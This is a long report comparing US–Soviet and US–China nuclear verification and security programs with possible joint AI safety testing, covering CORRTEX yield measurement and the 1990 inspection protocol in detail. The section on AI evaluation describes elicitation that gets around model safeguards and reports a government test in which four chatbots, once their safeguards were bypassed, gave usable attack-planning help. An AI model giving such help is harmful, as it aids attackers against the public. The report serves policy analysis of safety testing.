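# Nuclear security cooperation between rivals as a precedent for joint AI testing with China

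## Which nuclear programs are the precedent, and for what kind of AI testing?

Between 1988 and 2016 the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union, then with Russia, and also with China on some of the most closely guarded technology governments have. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. After the Soviet Union broke up, American and Russian weapon designers worked together to protect plutonium and enriched uranium from theft. American and Chinese laboratories exchanged methods for securing nuclear material in the 1990s, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training center in Beijing. All of these programs faced the question of whether rivals could test or secure something dangerous together without revealing secrets to each other.

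American and Chinese companies train most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Officials in both countries worry that such a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The harm could cross borders whichever company trained the model, so some researchers want specialists from the two countries to cooperate on safety, and perhaps to test models together. They often cite nuclear history as evidence that this can work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) opens with the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) of 1988 as a case of two superpowers collaborating during an intense rivalry.

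"Nuclear cooperation" covers four quite different arrangements, and a reader who thinks of only one will draw the wrong lesson about the others.

### The four programs

| Program | Partners | Purpose | What the partners handled | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | United States and Soviet Union | Settle how to check the size of underground nuclear tests | Two nuclear explosions, one in Nevada and one near Semipalatinsk | Finished as planned; the treaty it served won ratification in 1990 |
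| Post-Soviet laboratory-to-laboratory programs, from 1992 | Weapons laboratories of the United States and Russia | Keep nuclear material from theft and weapon scientists in useful work | Plutonium, enriched uranium and methods for checking warheads | Russia stopped most of the joint security work at the end of 2014 |
| US–China laboratory exchange, 1990s | Weapons laboratories of the United States and China | Help China secure its weapons and material; draw it into arms control | Methods for guarding and counting material and for monitoring treaties | Stopped in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese espionage |
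| Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security (COE), agreed in 2011 | Governments of the United States and China | Train people who guard and account for nuclear material | Training courses and security equipment | Joint construction ended with the opening in 2016; China runs the center |

The treaty in the first row is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which banned underground weapon tests with a yield (energy release) above 150 kilotons of TNT. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, a dispute over how to verify that limit delayed ratification for years.

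How dangerous an object is doesn't determine how much a visitor can learn from it. Nuclear explosions are extremely dangerous, yet the United States and the Soviet Union measured two of them on site in the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) and later ratified their testing treaty. American and Chinese laboratories mostly exchanged methods for guarding nuclear material and monitoring treaties. That work seems less dangerous, but the program collapsed in a spy scandal. Neither program with China included a joint measurement of a weapon or an explosion, so citing the JVE to support testing AI models with Beijing relies on the Soviet record.

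### What a weapons laboratory has to guard

A weapons laboratory is a government research center that designs nuclear weapons and certifies that they are safe and reliable. In the United States, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. The Soviet Union put its two design laboratories in the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk, and Russia inherited both laboratories. China's main laboratory is in Sichuan province. All of these laboratories also do a great deal of ordinary physics research, through which their staff came to know foreign colleagues.

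Governments needed weapons specialists for cooperation because almost nobody else understood the technical questions. Diplomats could not resolve the dispute over the 1974 treaty, so in 1987 both governments sent senior specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help. The specialists' knowledge also made them a risk, because a physicist who can judge whether a measurement is accurate can also judge what else it reveals.

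The general principle of a nuclear weapon has been public since the 1940s, but governments still protect the details: shapes, dimensions, materials, and the way a small fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion one. These details would help a country or group without a bomb build one sooner. They would help a rival with its own arsenal make lighter warheads with fewer failed designs, and perhaps give it a clue to how the other side's warheads could be disabled. They become more valuable once states stop testing, because weapon designers can then no longer test new ideas with an explosion. American law is unusually strict. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has marked it secret.

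Countries can share some safety knowledge without revealing their weapon designs. Bucknall and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of its Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorization. The United States benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to fire by accident or by mutiny, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away anything sensitive about the weapons. Much of the argument over joint AI testing is about whether AI has an equivalent, something that would improve a rival's safety and could be explained without revealing sensitive information.

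Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies. Cooperation makes that work harder because it admits people whom security officers normally keep out. Counterintelligence exposure means what a rival's staff could learn or copy, and whom they could recruit, because cooperation gave them access. Visitors can notice the layout of a building or which questions their host avoids. Over months of friendly contact, they can learn who is short of money or bitter about a promotion. A borrowed instrument or a shared computer gives them something to copy. Exposure exists whether or not anyone uses it. Arguments about it are hard to settle afterwards, partly because a lack of evidence can mean either that no one spied or that the spying was done well.

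Early nuclear contacts with China exposed its weapons program to the United States, although Americans tend to discuss exposure as a risk to their own side. Yanliang Pan, writing in *The Foreign Service Journal*, describes how the Chinese nuclear physicist Yang Fujia arranged for American weapon scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including the Lop Nur test site in the northwest. There they gathered information on the geology and depth of the test tunnels. The same explosion shakes the ground differently in different rock, so this information later allowed the United States to estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. Pan, who favors a cautious revival of civil nuclear cooperation, presents the visits as a benefit to the United States, but a Chinese security officer could see them as a leak.

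### What an AI evaluation needs, and what is secret in it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by adjusting an enormous quantity of numbers, called model weights, until it produces the right output. The weights are, for practical purposes, the model itself. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, for example by training away its safeguards, without the developer's help. Unlike a warhead, the weights are a computer file, so a thief with enough access could copy them and leave the original in place.

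An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluations that matter for cooperation between governments test for dangerous abilities, especially in hacking and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A tester starts from a harm, such as an attack on a computer network, and works out which steps are hard for people. For each of those steps, the tester writes questions with known answers or sets up a task in which the model controls a practice computer and has to break into another. The tester runs each item many times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, then compares the score with that of human specialists or of novices with only a search engine. Testers still have to judge how much the model would help a real attacker, because scores alone cannot establish that.

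A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester asked badly. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, by rewording the request, supplying tools, allowing more attempts, training the model further on similar tasks or getting around its safeguards. A test that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, ran on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring of 2026 shows why this matters. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the safeguards on all four worked at first, with refusals and account suspensions. Within 12 hours of testing on each, investigators had got past them and obtained usable information for planning an attack. An evaluator who had stopped early would have written a reassuring report. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical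 significance or to rank the four.

Government testers therefore want more access to models than the public gets. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, describes agreements that provide it. Developers let government testers examine models before release and frequently give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, the testers had completed more than 40 evaluations. Testers also need computing power and people with specialist knowledge, such as which step in growing a pathogen amateurs usually fail at.

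This leaves at least three things in an evaluation that somebody wants to keep secret, and they belong to different owners.

A model's weights belong to its developer, usually a private company, whereas in the nuclear case the two governments owned everything involved. An American agency that tests a company's model under a voluntary agreement cannot offer that model to a Chinese partner.

The tester has to protect its questions, because if they leak, a developer can train on them, by accident or on purpose, and the score no longer shows what the model can do. Questions about weapons are also sensitive because a good question reveals what its author considers the hard part. A list of the steps that American weapon specialists think a model must not help with would show someone trying to build a weapon what to study. Bucknall and colleagues note more generally that evaluations for chemical,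 biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve sensitive national security information that could leak to the partner.

Elicitation methods are kept secret because a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a tester will also work for a criminal. GAO withheld the prompts and methods from its published report. Some of these methods also make a model more useful in general, so a rival that learned them might improve its own products.

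It is awkward to keep both the model's weights and the test questions at home during a test. Either the tester sends its questions to a model running on the developer's machines, or the developer sends the model, including its weights, to the tester's machines. A contract and a security clearance are enough to manage this between an American company and an American agency, but they would not be enough between Washington and Beijing.

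### Who tests now, and what "together" could mean

In the United States, the job falls to a small office in the Commerce Department, recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found in November 2026 that the office had no permanent leader, no new public research and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. China has no single office of this kind and relies on state-backed institutes and universities, several of which formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025. American and British testers have run joint exercises, but the American and Chinese bodies do not test models together. The furthest the two governments had publicly gone by late November was a dialogue in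 which they expect to exchange best practices for evaluating models, according to a speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The nuclear programs are precedents for different kinds of AI project. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a common goal independently and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly, and the nuclear programs include both. Teaching Chinese evaluators to design sound tests would resemble the Beijing training center. Helping a rival's companies protect their model weights from theft would resemble the work at Russian storage sites. Only the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) resembles two teams of evaluators examining the same model, each with instruments it trusts.

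Even there, the precedent is an imperfect match. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms or refutes an existing claim, from work that uncovers new information about a system, and they put evaluations in the second group. Under the test ban treaty, an inspector had to find out whether a yield was above or below 150 kilotons. An AI evaluator asks what a model can do, and the answer may surprise its developer. It is harder to limit what the other side learns from such an open question than from measuring a number. This fits Bucknall and colleagues' conclusion that rivals could cooperate more easily on research on verification methods and shared protocols than on evaluations, though they do not advise against trying evaluations.

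### Three tests for a precedent

How much each nuclear program can teach about AI depends on what it protected, what it verified and what outlived it.

Protection concerns which secrets each side kept while the other was inside its facilities, and how it kept them. The Open Skies Treaty is a clear example, though it is not one of the four programs. It let states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory but allowed only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much detail a foreign camera could record. A program passes if its limits worked by design. If the secrets stayed safe only because nobody tried to get them, the program shows very little, but the two cases can look identical for years.

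A program counts as verification only if it let one side check a claim that it could not check before. It also matters whose equipment did the checking, because a government can trust a reading from a rival's instrument only as much as it trusts the rival. Some worthwhile cooperation does not meet this standard. For example, a course that teaches guards to keep better records may prevent a theft without giving the other government any information about what is in the vault.

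What outlived a program is the hardest of the three to judge, because the participants tended to value something else. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada in 1988, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists", rather than the procedures or the equipment. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the laboratory at Snezhinsk, credited the experiment with creating the trust that all the later joint work depended on. There is no reason to doubt either man, and personal trust did help. But the people who hold it retire, and their successors may never meet. The standard here is a habit of verification, meaning a checking practice that both sides keep using after its first sponsors and political occasion are gone. A friendship between two physicists who met at the Nevada Test Site doesn't meet that standard,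 but a measurement that their governments still exchanged after both had died would.

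## How did the United States and the Soviet Union measure each other's nuclear tests in 1988?

Each government sent scientists to the other's test site, where they put cables in the ground close to a nuclear device and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed them. Both countries already used such sensors on their own tests but had not let a rival use them before. They agreed to do so because they had argued for more than a decade about whether Soviet explosions were larger than the treaty allowed.

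### A limit in force but not ratified

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. It limited tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, trace that limit to bargaining inside the American government. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the figure to 150 after learning that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Experts thought seismometers outside the Soviet Union could monitor any of the three limits.

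The limit took effect in 1976, although neither country had ratified the treaty. President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted to ban all nuclear tests and saw a partial limit as a distraction. President Ronald Reagan opposed further limits on testing, and his administration argued that the United States could not verify the existing one. Both governments promised to respect the limit anyway. From 1981 until 1990, the American executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

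Those who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleague Ines Cifuentes studied the seven largest Soviet explosions of 1976 to 1982 and concluded that all were close to 150 kilotons.

### Why Soviet explosions looked too big

Until 1988 the United States estimated the yields of Soviet underground tests from seismic waves recorded at distant stations. In this method, analysts measure the height of the P waves, the first seismic waves to arrive, at many stations and average the results into a magnitude. They convert the magnitude into a yield with a curve fitted to past explosions of known size.

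The State Department put the uncertainty of this method at a factor of two, meaning that 95 of every 100 estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons (Lamb 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*). Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. This was possible but unlikely, since a 300-kiloton explosion has about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and two such explosions have about one chance in 1,600 of both doing so. A cheating government also cannot choose the direction of the error, so a 200-kiloton test might be measured at 250. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the uncertainty for this reason, expecting that any Soviet program of illegal tests big enough to matter militarily would be detected.

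Analysts can reduce random error by combining several kinds of wave or looking at many tests, but this doesn't reduce an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. The difference in geology between the two test sites caused an error of this kind. The upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust, is unusually hot under Nevada, and hot rock weakens P waves. The rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is colder and more stable, so it weakens the waves less. An explosion there produces a larger signal at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada. American scientists had seen the effect as early as 1965, when the curve for Nevada gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion they set off in Alaska.

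Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada relationship for large explosions, which makes it possible to see how much the correction matters:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. With no correction for geology, the formula gives about 630 kilotons, which would be a flagrant violation. Evernden and Marsh measured the bias between Semipalatinsk and Nevada at about 0.45 magnitude units, and subtracting it lowers the estimate to about 173 kilotons. The US government admitted in 1977 that it needed a correction but set it at only 0.2, which gives about 355 kilotons.

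Accounts differ on why the government chose such a small number. Evernden and Marsh write that it never gave its reasons. Van der Vink and Paine say scientists advising the Air Force made the choice because they wanted to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. If that was the aim, the choice achieved it, but it also made tests near the limit look like violations.

Even with the larger correction, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest Soviet tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. They thought the tests might have slightly exceeded the limit, or that the excess might come from a still greater bias, the rock around the explosions, or small errors in the curves. The treaty also came with an understanding that a country might slightly exceed the limit by accident once or twice a year, since designers cannot predict a yield exactly. Seismologists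 could therefore rule out the most alarming claims, but in 1987 they couldn't prove that the Soviet Union had never exceeded the limit.

An explosion of known yield at Semipalatinsk would have determined the correction directly. To supply such data, the treaty required each government to disclose the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area, but only once the treaty was ratified. American officials cited uncertainty about Soviet yields as a reason not to ratify, and without ratification they could not get the data that would have reduced that uncertainty.

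### From a crushed cable to a yield

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for a different method, CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). It estimates a test's yield from the speed of the shock wave in the first few thousandths of a second, while the wave is still within meters of the device.

A crew drills a satellite hole parallel to the one that holds the nuclear device. For a test near 150 kilotons, the device sits about 650 meters underground, and the satellite hole has to pass within about 10 meters of the device. The crew lowers a coaxial cable into the satellite hole and connects it to a recorder on the surface. The recorder is the size of a suitcase, according to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*.

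The recorder sends electrical pulses down the cable at intervals of 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse travels at about 200,000 kilometers per second and reflects off the end, so the round-trip time gives the cable's length. When the device explodes, a burst of electromagnetic energy reaches the recorder and marks the starting time. The shock wave spreads outward with such pressure that the rock behaves like a fluid, crushing and short-circuiting the cable as it goes. Later pulses reflect off the highest crushed point instead of the end, so their round trips get shorter as the shock wave climbs.

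If the cable hangs at a horizontal distance d from the device, and the shock wave has crushed it up to a height s above the device, the wave's radius R is the square root of d² + s². Repeating this calculation for every pulse gives the radius over time.

The last step is to find the yield that fits the record. Lamb gives the formula that American analysts used, which scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory derived from past tests:

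R = a × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^b

Here R is the radius in meters, t is the time since the explosion in milliseconds and W is the yield in kilotons. The constants are a = 6.29 and b = 0.475. The formula works only from about 0.1 × W^(1/3) to 0.5 × W^(1/3) milliseconds after the explosion. For 150 kilotons, that is 0.53 to 2.7 milliseconds, which is long enough for about 200 readings at the recorder's fastest setting.

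One millisecond falls within this period for both 100 and 150 kilotons, so the two yields can be compared at that time. With t = 1, the formula reduces to R = 6.29 × W^0.175, which gives a shock radius of 14.1 meters for 100 kilotons and 15.1 meters for 150 kilotons. Fifty percent more energy increases the radius by only one meter, or about 7 percent.

The analyst has to work backward from radius to yield, which magnifies any error. Solving the formula for W at one millisecond gives W = (R / 6.29)^5.71, so a 1 percent error in the radius becomes an error of nearly 6 percent in the yield. Suppose the true yield is 150 kilotons, but the surveyors misjudged the distance between cable and device, making the analyst's radius wrong by a meter. The formula gives about 101 kilotons if the radius is a meter too short and about 216 if it is a meter too long. This agrees with Lamb's estimate that a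 one-meter error changes the calculated yield by about 50 kilotons near the limit.

The electronics are accurate enough for this. Lamb puts their typical error in locating the crushed point at about five centimeters, which shifts the yield estimate by about 3 kilotons at one millisecond. Surveying is harder, because a crew has to know the paths of two holes, each more than 600 meters deep, to within a small fraction of a meter. American crews used laser or gyroscopic instruments to survey them. Taking hundreds of readings does not correct a surveying error, because they all rely on the same wrong distance.

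The rock can also cause errors. The Los Alamos formula is based on measurements in the rocks where the United States had tested, rather than on theory. In those rocks, the shock radius depends very little on the type of rock during the short period that the formula covers. Lamb applied the formula to data from Piledriver, a 62-kiloton explosion in granite, and got a yield very close to the announced one. For a small explosion in loose sediment, it gave about 60 percent of the true yield. Long containers around the device can also distort the shock wave. *Hydrodynamic Methods for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (Lamb, Sullivan and colleagues, 1992) later gave a physical explanation for why the rock matters so little during that short period, and its model of the shock wave reproduced the yields of six explosions to within 8 percent. In 1988, however, confidence in CORRTEX at a Soviet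 site depended on Soviet rock behaving like American rock.

The State Department claimed an accuracy of 15 percent for tests above 50 kilotons at the Nevada Test Site. At Semipalatinsk it expected an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, so an estimate of 150 kilotons could be about 35 kilotons too high or 45 too low. Lamb put the uncertainty of the best seismic methods at a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 if analysts used only stations outside the Soviet Union and had no known yields from the site. With known yields to correct for geology, seismology could also reach 1.3.

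### Two explosions, four weeks apart

The two governments began talks on testing in 1986. The Soviet Union wanted a complete ban, checked with seismometers, and the United States wanted Moscow to accept CORRTEX to verify the existing treaty. In April 1987 the Soviet Union suggested comparing the methods on real explosions at both countries' test sites. At their Washington summit that December, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment.

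The Soviet Union originally proposed that each country explode its own nuclear device at the other's test site. The visitors would then have known the yield from the design of their own device and could have checked every measurement against it. In the final plan each country exploded its own device at home, so the visitors had no such figure. The governments instead agreed to treat one measurement as the true yield, the one from a cable in the same hole as the device. One use of the cable method thus became the standard for judging the other measurements. The choice was practical because Americans had used CORRTEX in that position about 100 times and in a satellite hole only a few times.

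In January 1988, 20 testing experts from each country visited the other's test site, and drilling began in March. The governments signed the detailed agreement at the Moscow summit on May 31. The agreement, 105 pages with its annex, gave each side the right to measure both explosions with cables in both holes and with its own seismic stations. It also set the yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, so each government knew roughly what to expect. In late June, twelve years after the limit took effect, the governments exchanged yields and seismic records for five past tests each.

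By then the visiting teams were living at the test sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported 33 Soviet scientists in Nevada that June and 34 American technicians at the Soviet site. The cables could also pick up electrical signals that would have revealed the weapon's design, so equipment and procedures had to keep the visitors from learning about the weapon.

The United States set off its explosion, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on August 17. In a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available and said it hoped the experiment would persuade the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. The Soviet team measured the explosion with its own cables and with seismic stations. The Soviet Union set off its explosion near Semipalatinsk on September 14, and the American team measured it with CORRTEX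 in both holes. Lamb notes that the United States had decided not to collect seismic data near that explosion because it favored the cable method so strongly.

### What the measurements showed

Neither government published official results, so the public figures come from the press and from independent seismologists.

| | Nevada, August 17 | Semipalatinsk, September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected or agreed yield | About 140 kilotons | 100 to 150 kilotons |
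| Cables at the site | 155 and 163 (American) | 115 (American) and 122 (Soviet) |
| Distant seismometers | About 140 | 113 and 113 to 117 (independent estimates) |

The Nevada results embarrassed the United States. Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while seismic readings put it near the planned 140. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under a headline saying the American system had registered an American "violation". The chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, answered that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither government had a problem with it.

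If the yield was 140 kilotons, the higher reading was off by about 16 percent. That error is within the factor of 1.3 claimed for Soviet sites but slightly more than the 15 percent claimed for Nevada. Lamb calculated that, with the accuracy claimed for Nevada, a single reading would exceed 160 kilotons about once in 40 tries, and two readings would include one above 150 and another above 160 about once in 300. The calculation assumes that the two errors were unrelated, but cables a few meters apart in the same rock might well share an error. The US Department of Energy reportedly decided to settle the matter by radiochemistry, which estimates yield from the atoms an explosion leaves behind. Governments rarely consider that method for treaty inspections because it can reveal how a weapon works.

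The Semipalatinsk measurements agreed much better. The two on-site figures were 115 and 122 kilotons, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Sykes (1991), *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*. Sykes and Ekström (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated 113 kilotons from P waves and waves that travel along the Earth's surface. They used curves derived before the experiment, so they had not adjusted their method to match its result. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, obtained 113 to 117 kilotons. They fixed their scale with a single Soviet explosion from 1965, whose yield they took to be 111 kilotons. If that figure was 10 percent too low, all their estimates were as well.

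The four estimates came from different instruments and teams and were within about 8 percent of one another, which is good evidence that the seismologists had the geological correction about right. But they covered only one explosion, and the surface waves alone were consistent with a yield as high as 145 kilotons. Sykes wrote that, as of 1991, this was still the only Soviet test whose yield foreign experts had measured on site, and the official data remained secret. According to Van der Vink and Paine, the United States refused to release the data even though the Soviet Union had agreed to publication. Lawyers and environmentalists sued for the data, but a court dismissed their case after the Soviet Union broke up.

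### The protocol of 1990

The negotiators had decided in 1987 to keep the treaty's text and write a new protocol setting out how each country could check the other. According to Lamb and colleagues, the protocol lets a country use shock-wave methods such as CORRTEX on the other's tests when the planned yield is above 50 kilotons, the only range in which the United States had claimed good accuracy for CORRTEX. Smaller explosions are harder to measure because the cable has to be much closer to the device. Lamb estimated that for a yield between 1 and 10 kilotons, the satellite hole containing the cable would have to run within 2 to 5 meters of the hole containing the device, which was at or beyond what drilling crews could then do.

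The United States softened its accusations at about the same time. In its February 1990 report to Congress, the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit. On September 25, 1990, the Senate unanimously approved ratification of the 1974 treaty and its companion on nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as excavation. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test a month later, so American teams had little chance to use the new rules there.

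### Did anyone need the experiment?

Van der Vink and Paine think the technical case for on-site measurement was largely spurious. They cite the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress which found that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but gave no technical evidence when a congressional committee asked for it. The administration also rejected a 1987 proposal to install 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

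The political explanation is that CORRTEX suited officials who wanted to keep testing. A crew has to drill a hole beside the device weeks in advance, so the method cannot detect a secret test and is useless for checking a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who had left the Reagan administration the year before the experiment, wrote in 1988 that some in government regarded this limitation as a virtue, since discussing CORRTEX took up time that could have gone to negotiating a ban. His account is strong evidence about motive because he opposed a ban. However, Van der Vink and Paine had their own interests. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had installed its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site.

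The Soviet side may have had similar reasons. A foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Moscow had gone along with the American plan to avoid offending a president whose agreement it needed on larger arms cuts. Van der Vink and Paine also speculate that Soviet weapon designers welcomed CORRTEX because they, too, faced pressure at home to stop testing. If they are right, cooperation was easier because the experiment threatened neither country's weapons program. The experiment would then be a weaker precedent for AI if the companies and agencies taking part in a joint evaluation had more to lose.

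A good reply to the critics rests more on politics than physics. Evidence for the geological bias had existed since the early 1970s, but the US government resisted it for years. The officials alleging cheating would also have had to accept a purely seismic solution, and they found it harder to dismiss an on-site measurement by their own preferred method. Participants also told Lamb that the joint work let each side ask questions and resolve concerns, which was impossible with data from a distant station. Van der Vink and Paine themselves concede that Soviet and American acceptance of intrusive inspections set a useful precedent for a global test ban.

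The experiment's own effect on opinion in Washington is harder to judge. Evernden and Marsh reported in August 1987, before the summit that approved it, that the government was already moving toward the proper correction. The two countries also exchanged the yields of past tests in 1988, and Soviet scientists published many more the following year. Any of these might eventually have ended the accusations.

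Lamb, who was more sympathetic to CORRTEX than its critics, suggested a compromise in which each country would use it on a few explosions to calibrate its seismometers and then rely on them. This would keep most of the benefits without stationing dozens of foreign inspectors at a weapons test site. The Semipalatinsk explosion had already begun to provide such a calibration. The protocol nevertheless gave both countries the right to bring their cables back.

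## How could inspectors check a weapon without learning its design?

The two sides can agree in advance on the one fact the inspector needs, then use equipment that blocks all other information about the weapon. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) worked this way. Inspectors brought their own recorders, and the host supplied a switch that cut off unwanted signals. From the late 1990s, American and Russian engineers tried to do the same for plutonium and warheads with an information barrier. This equipment measures a secret object but shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

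### What a visitor could learn at a test site

According to Lamb, CORRTEX, the crushed-cable method, exposed the host in three ways. Foreign inspectors would be on site watching for about the eight to ten weeks it takes to drill the holes and lower the device. They would also have to examine the canister that holds the device, because a long canister distorts the shock wave. Their examination could reveal design details, especially in tests of directed-energy weapons, which are meant to focus part of an explosion's energy into a beam. Finally, the inspectors' cables would pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and a detailed recording of it would reveal how the device was designed and how well it worked.

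The pulse was an awkward problem because the inspectors needed it to tell when the explosion began. A small error in that time changes the calculated yield a great deal. In the Los Alamos formula, the yield calculated from a given shock radius is proportional to the elapsed time raised to the power −2.71. If an analyst reads the radius one millisecond after the explosion but believes 1.1 milliseconds have passed, a 194-kiloton explosion looks like 150 kilotons, exactly the treaty limit. A host that controlled the start signal could therefore hide a serious violation by shifting it a tenth of a millisecond earlier.

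### The rules of 1990

The protocol printed with the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) rarely explains its rules, but it is usually easy to see which of these exposures a rule addressed. In 1988 each team had put a cable in the same hole as the device. The protocol moved the inspectors' cables to a satellite hole about 11 meters away. This keeps their sensors away from the device and from the host's own instruments, which in an American test used 50 to 250 pipes and cables. The host's crew drills the satellite hole and may finish it before the inspectors arrive. Only the inspectors' equipment may go into it, and in a test of standard layout they may install at most six sensing cables. To keep the measurement accurate at that distance, the protocol lets the inspectors survey both holes and take rock samples from up to ten depths.

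A host might also want to test a device in an unusual layout that the cable method measures badly. The inspectors can then demand a reference test, which is an explosion with an ordinary layout between 300 and 2,000 meters away. They measure the reference test with cables and compare the seismic signals of the two explosions. This lets them check the unusual test without needing to understand its layout.

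The rule that does most to protect the weapon's design concerns the electromagnetic pulse. It requires each cable between the satellite hole and the inspectors' recorder to pass through an anti-intrusiveness device, which interrupts any signal unrelated to the yield measurement. The pulse comes at the very start of the explosion, but for a 150-kiloton test, the readings used in the Los Alamos formula begin about half a millisecond later. A switch can block the pulse and reconnect the cable in time for the shock wave. The protocol lets the host monitor an "interval of interruption", which suggests that the devices work this way.

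The host supplies these devices from models that both governments have approved. The inspectors install them while the host's staff watch, and neither side may touch one afterwards unless the other is watching. When everyone leaves the area before the explosion, the host takes sole control of the switch. The host could then spoil the measurement, but the inspectors would notice the missing data.

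The inspectors determine the start time with a separate unit, the trigger conditioner, which derives a timing signal from the pulse in one or two of their cables. The host may record this signal but may not interfere with it. The inspectors can also ask the host for its own start signal, accurate to one microsecond, and compare the two.

Secrets can also leak through electrical wiring. The protocol therefore gives each of the inspectors' recording stations its own electrical ground, under joint control. The host's monitoring station must be at least 50 meters away, and signals between the stations travel by fiber-optic cable, which carries light and no stray current.

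### Two sets of everything

A rival's recorder might contain a hidden second recorder, so the host receives a full set of the inspectors' equipment, with electrical diagrams, before they first use it. The host has 45 days to examine every component and reject in writing anything it considers intrusive or unsafe.

The inspectors bring two identical sets of the main equipment for a test, in containers they have sealed. On arrival, the host chooses one set for use and adds its own seals. It takes the other away and may examine it for up to 30 days with no inspector present. The inspectors may accompany the sealed set to the test site, where they check their seals before opening it. The host can therefore take apart one set, and the inspectors can still trust the other because the host has never been alone with it unsealed. If the inspectors bring only one set, they lose this assurance, because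 the host examines it in private before returning it.

The sensing cables get stricter treatment. The two sides pool the inspectors' two sets and divide them at random into two new ones, and the host chooses which to use and privately inspects the other. If the inspectors brought 12 cables and tampered with two, there would be about a 23 percent chance that both ended up in the set for use and escaped inspection. With three altered cables, the chance that all three escaped would fall to 9 percent. The random draw helps only if the host can recognize an altered cable, so the host may also cut up to 150 meters from the inspected set.

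After the explosion, the inspectors make two identical copies of their recordings. The host picks one, and the inspectors keep only the other. The host may then examine the used equipment for another 30 days, and under the protocol, wiping its memory doesn't count as damage.

Other rules limited what inspectors could see and protected the equipment when one side was absent.

| Rule in the 1990 protocol | What it protected |
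|---|---|
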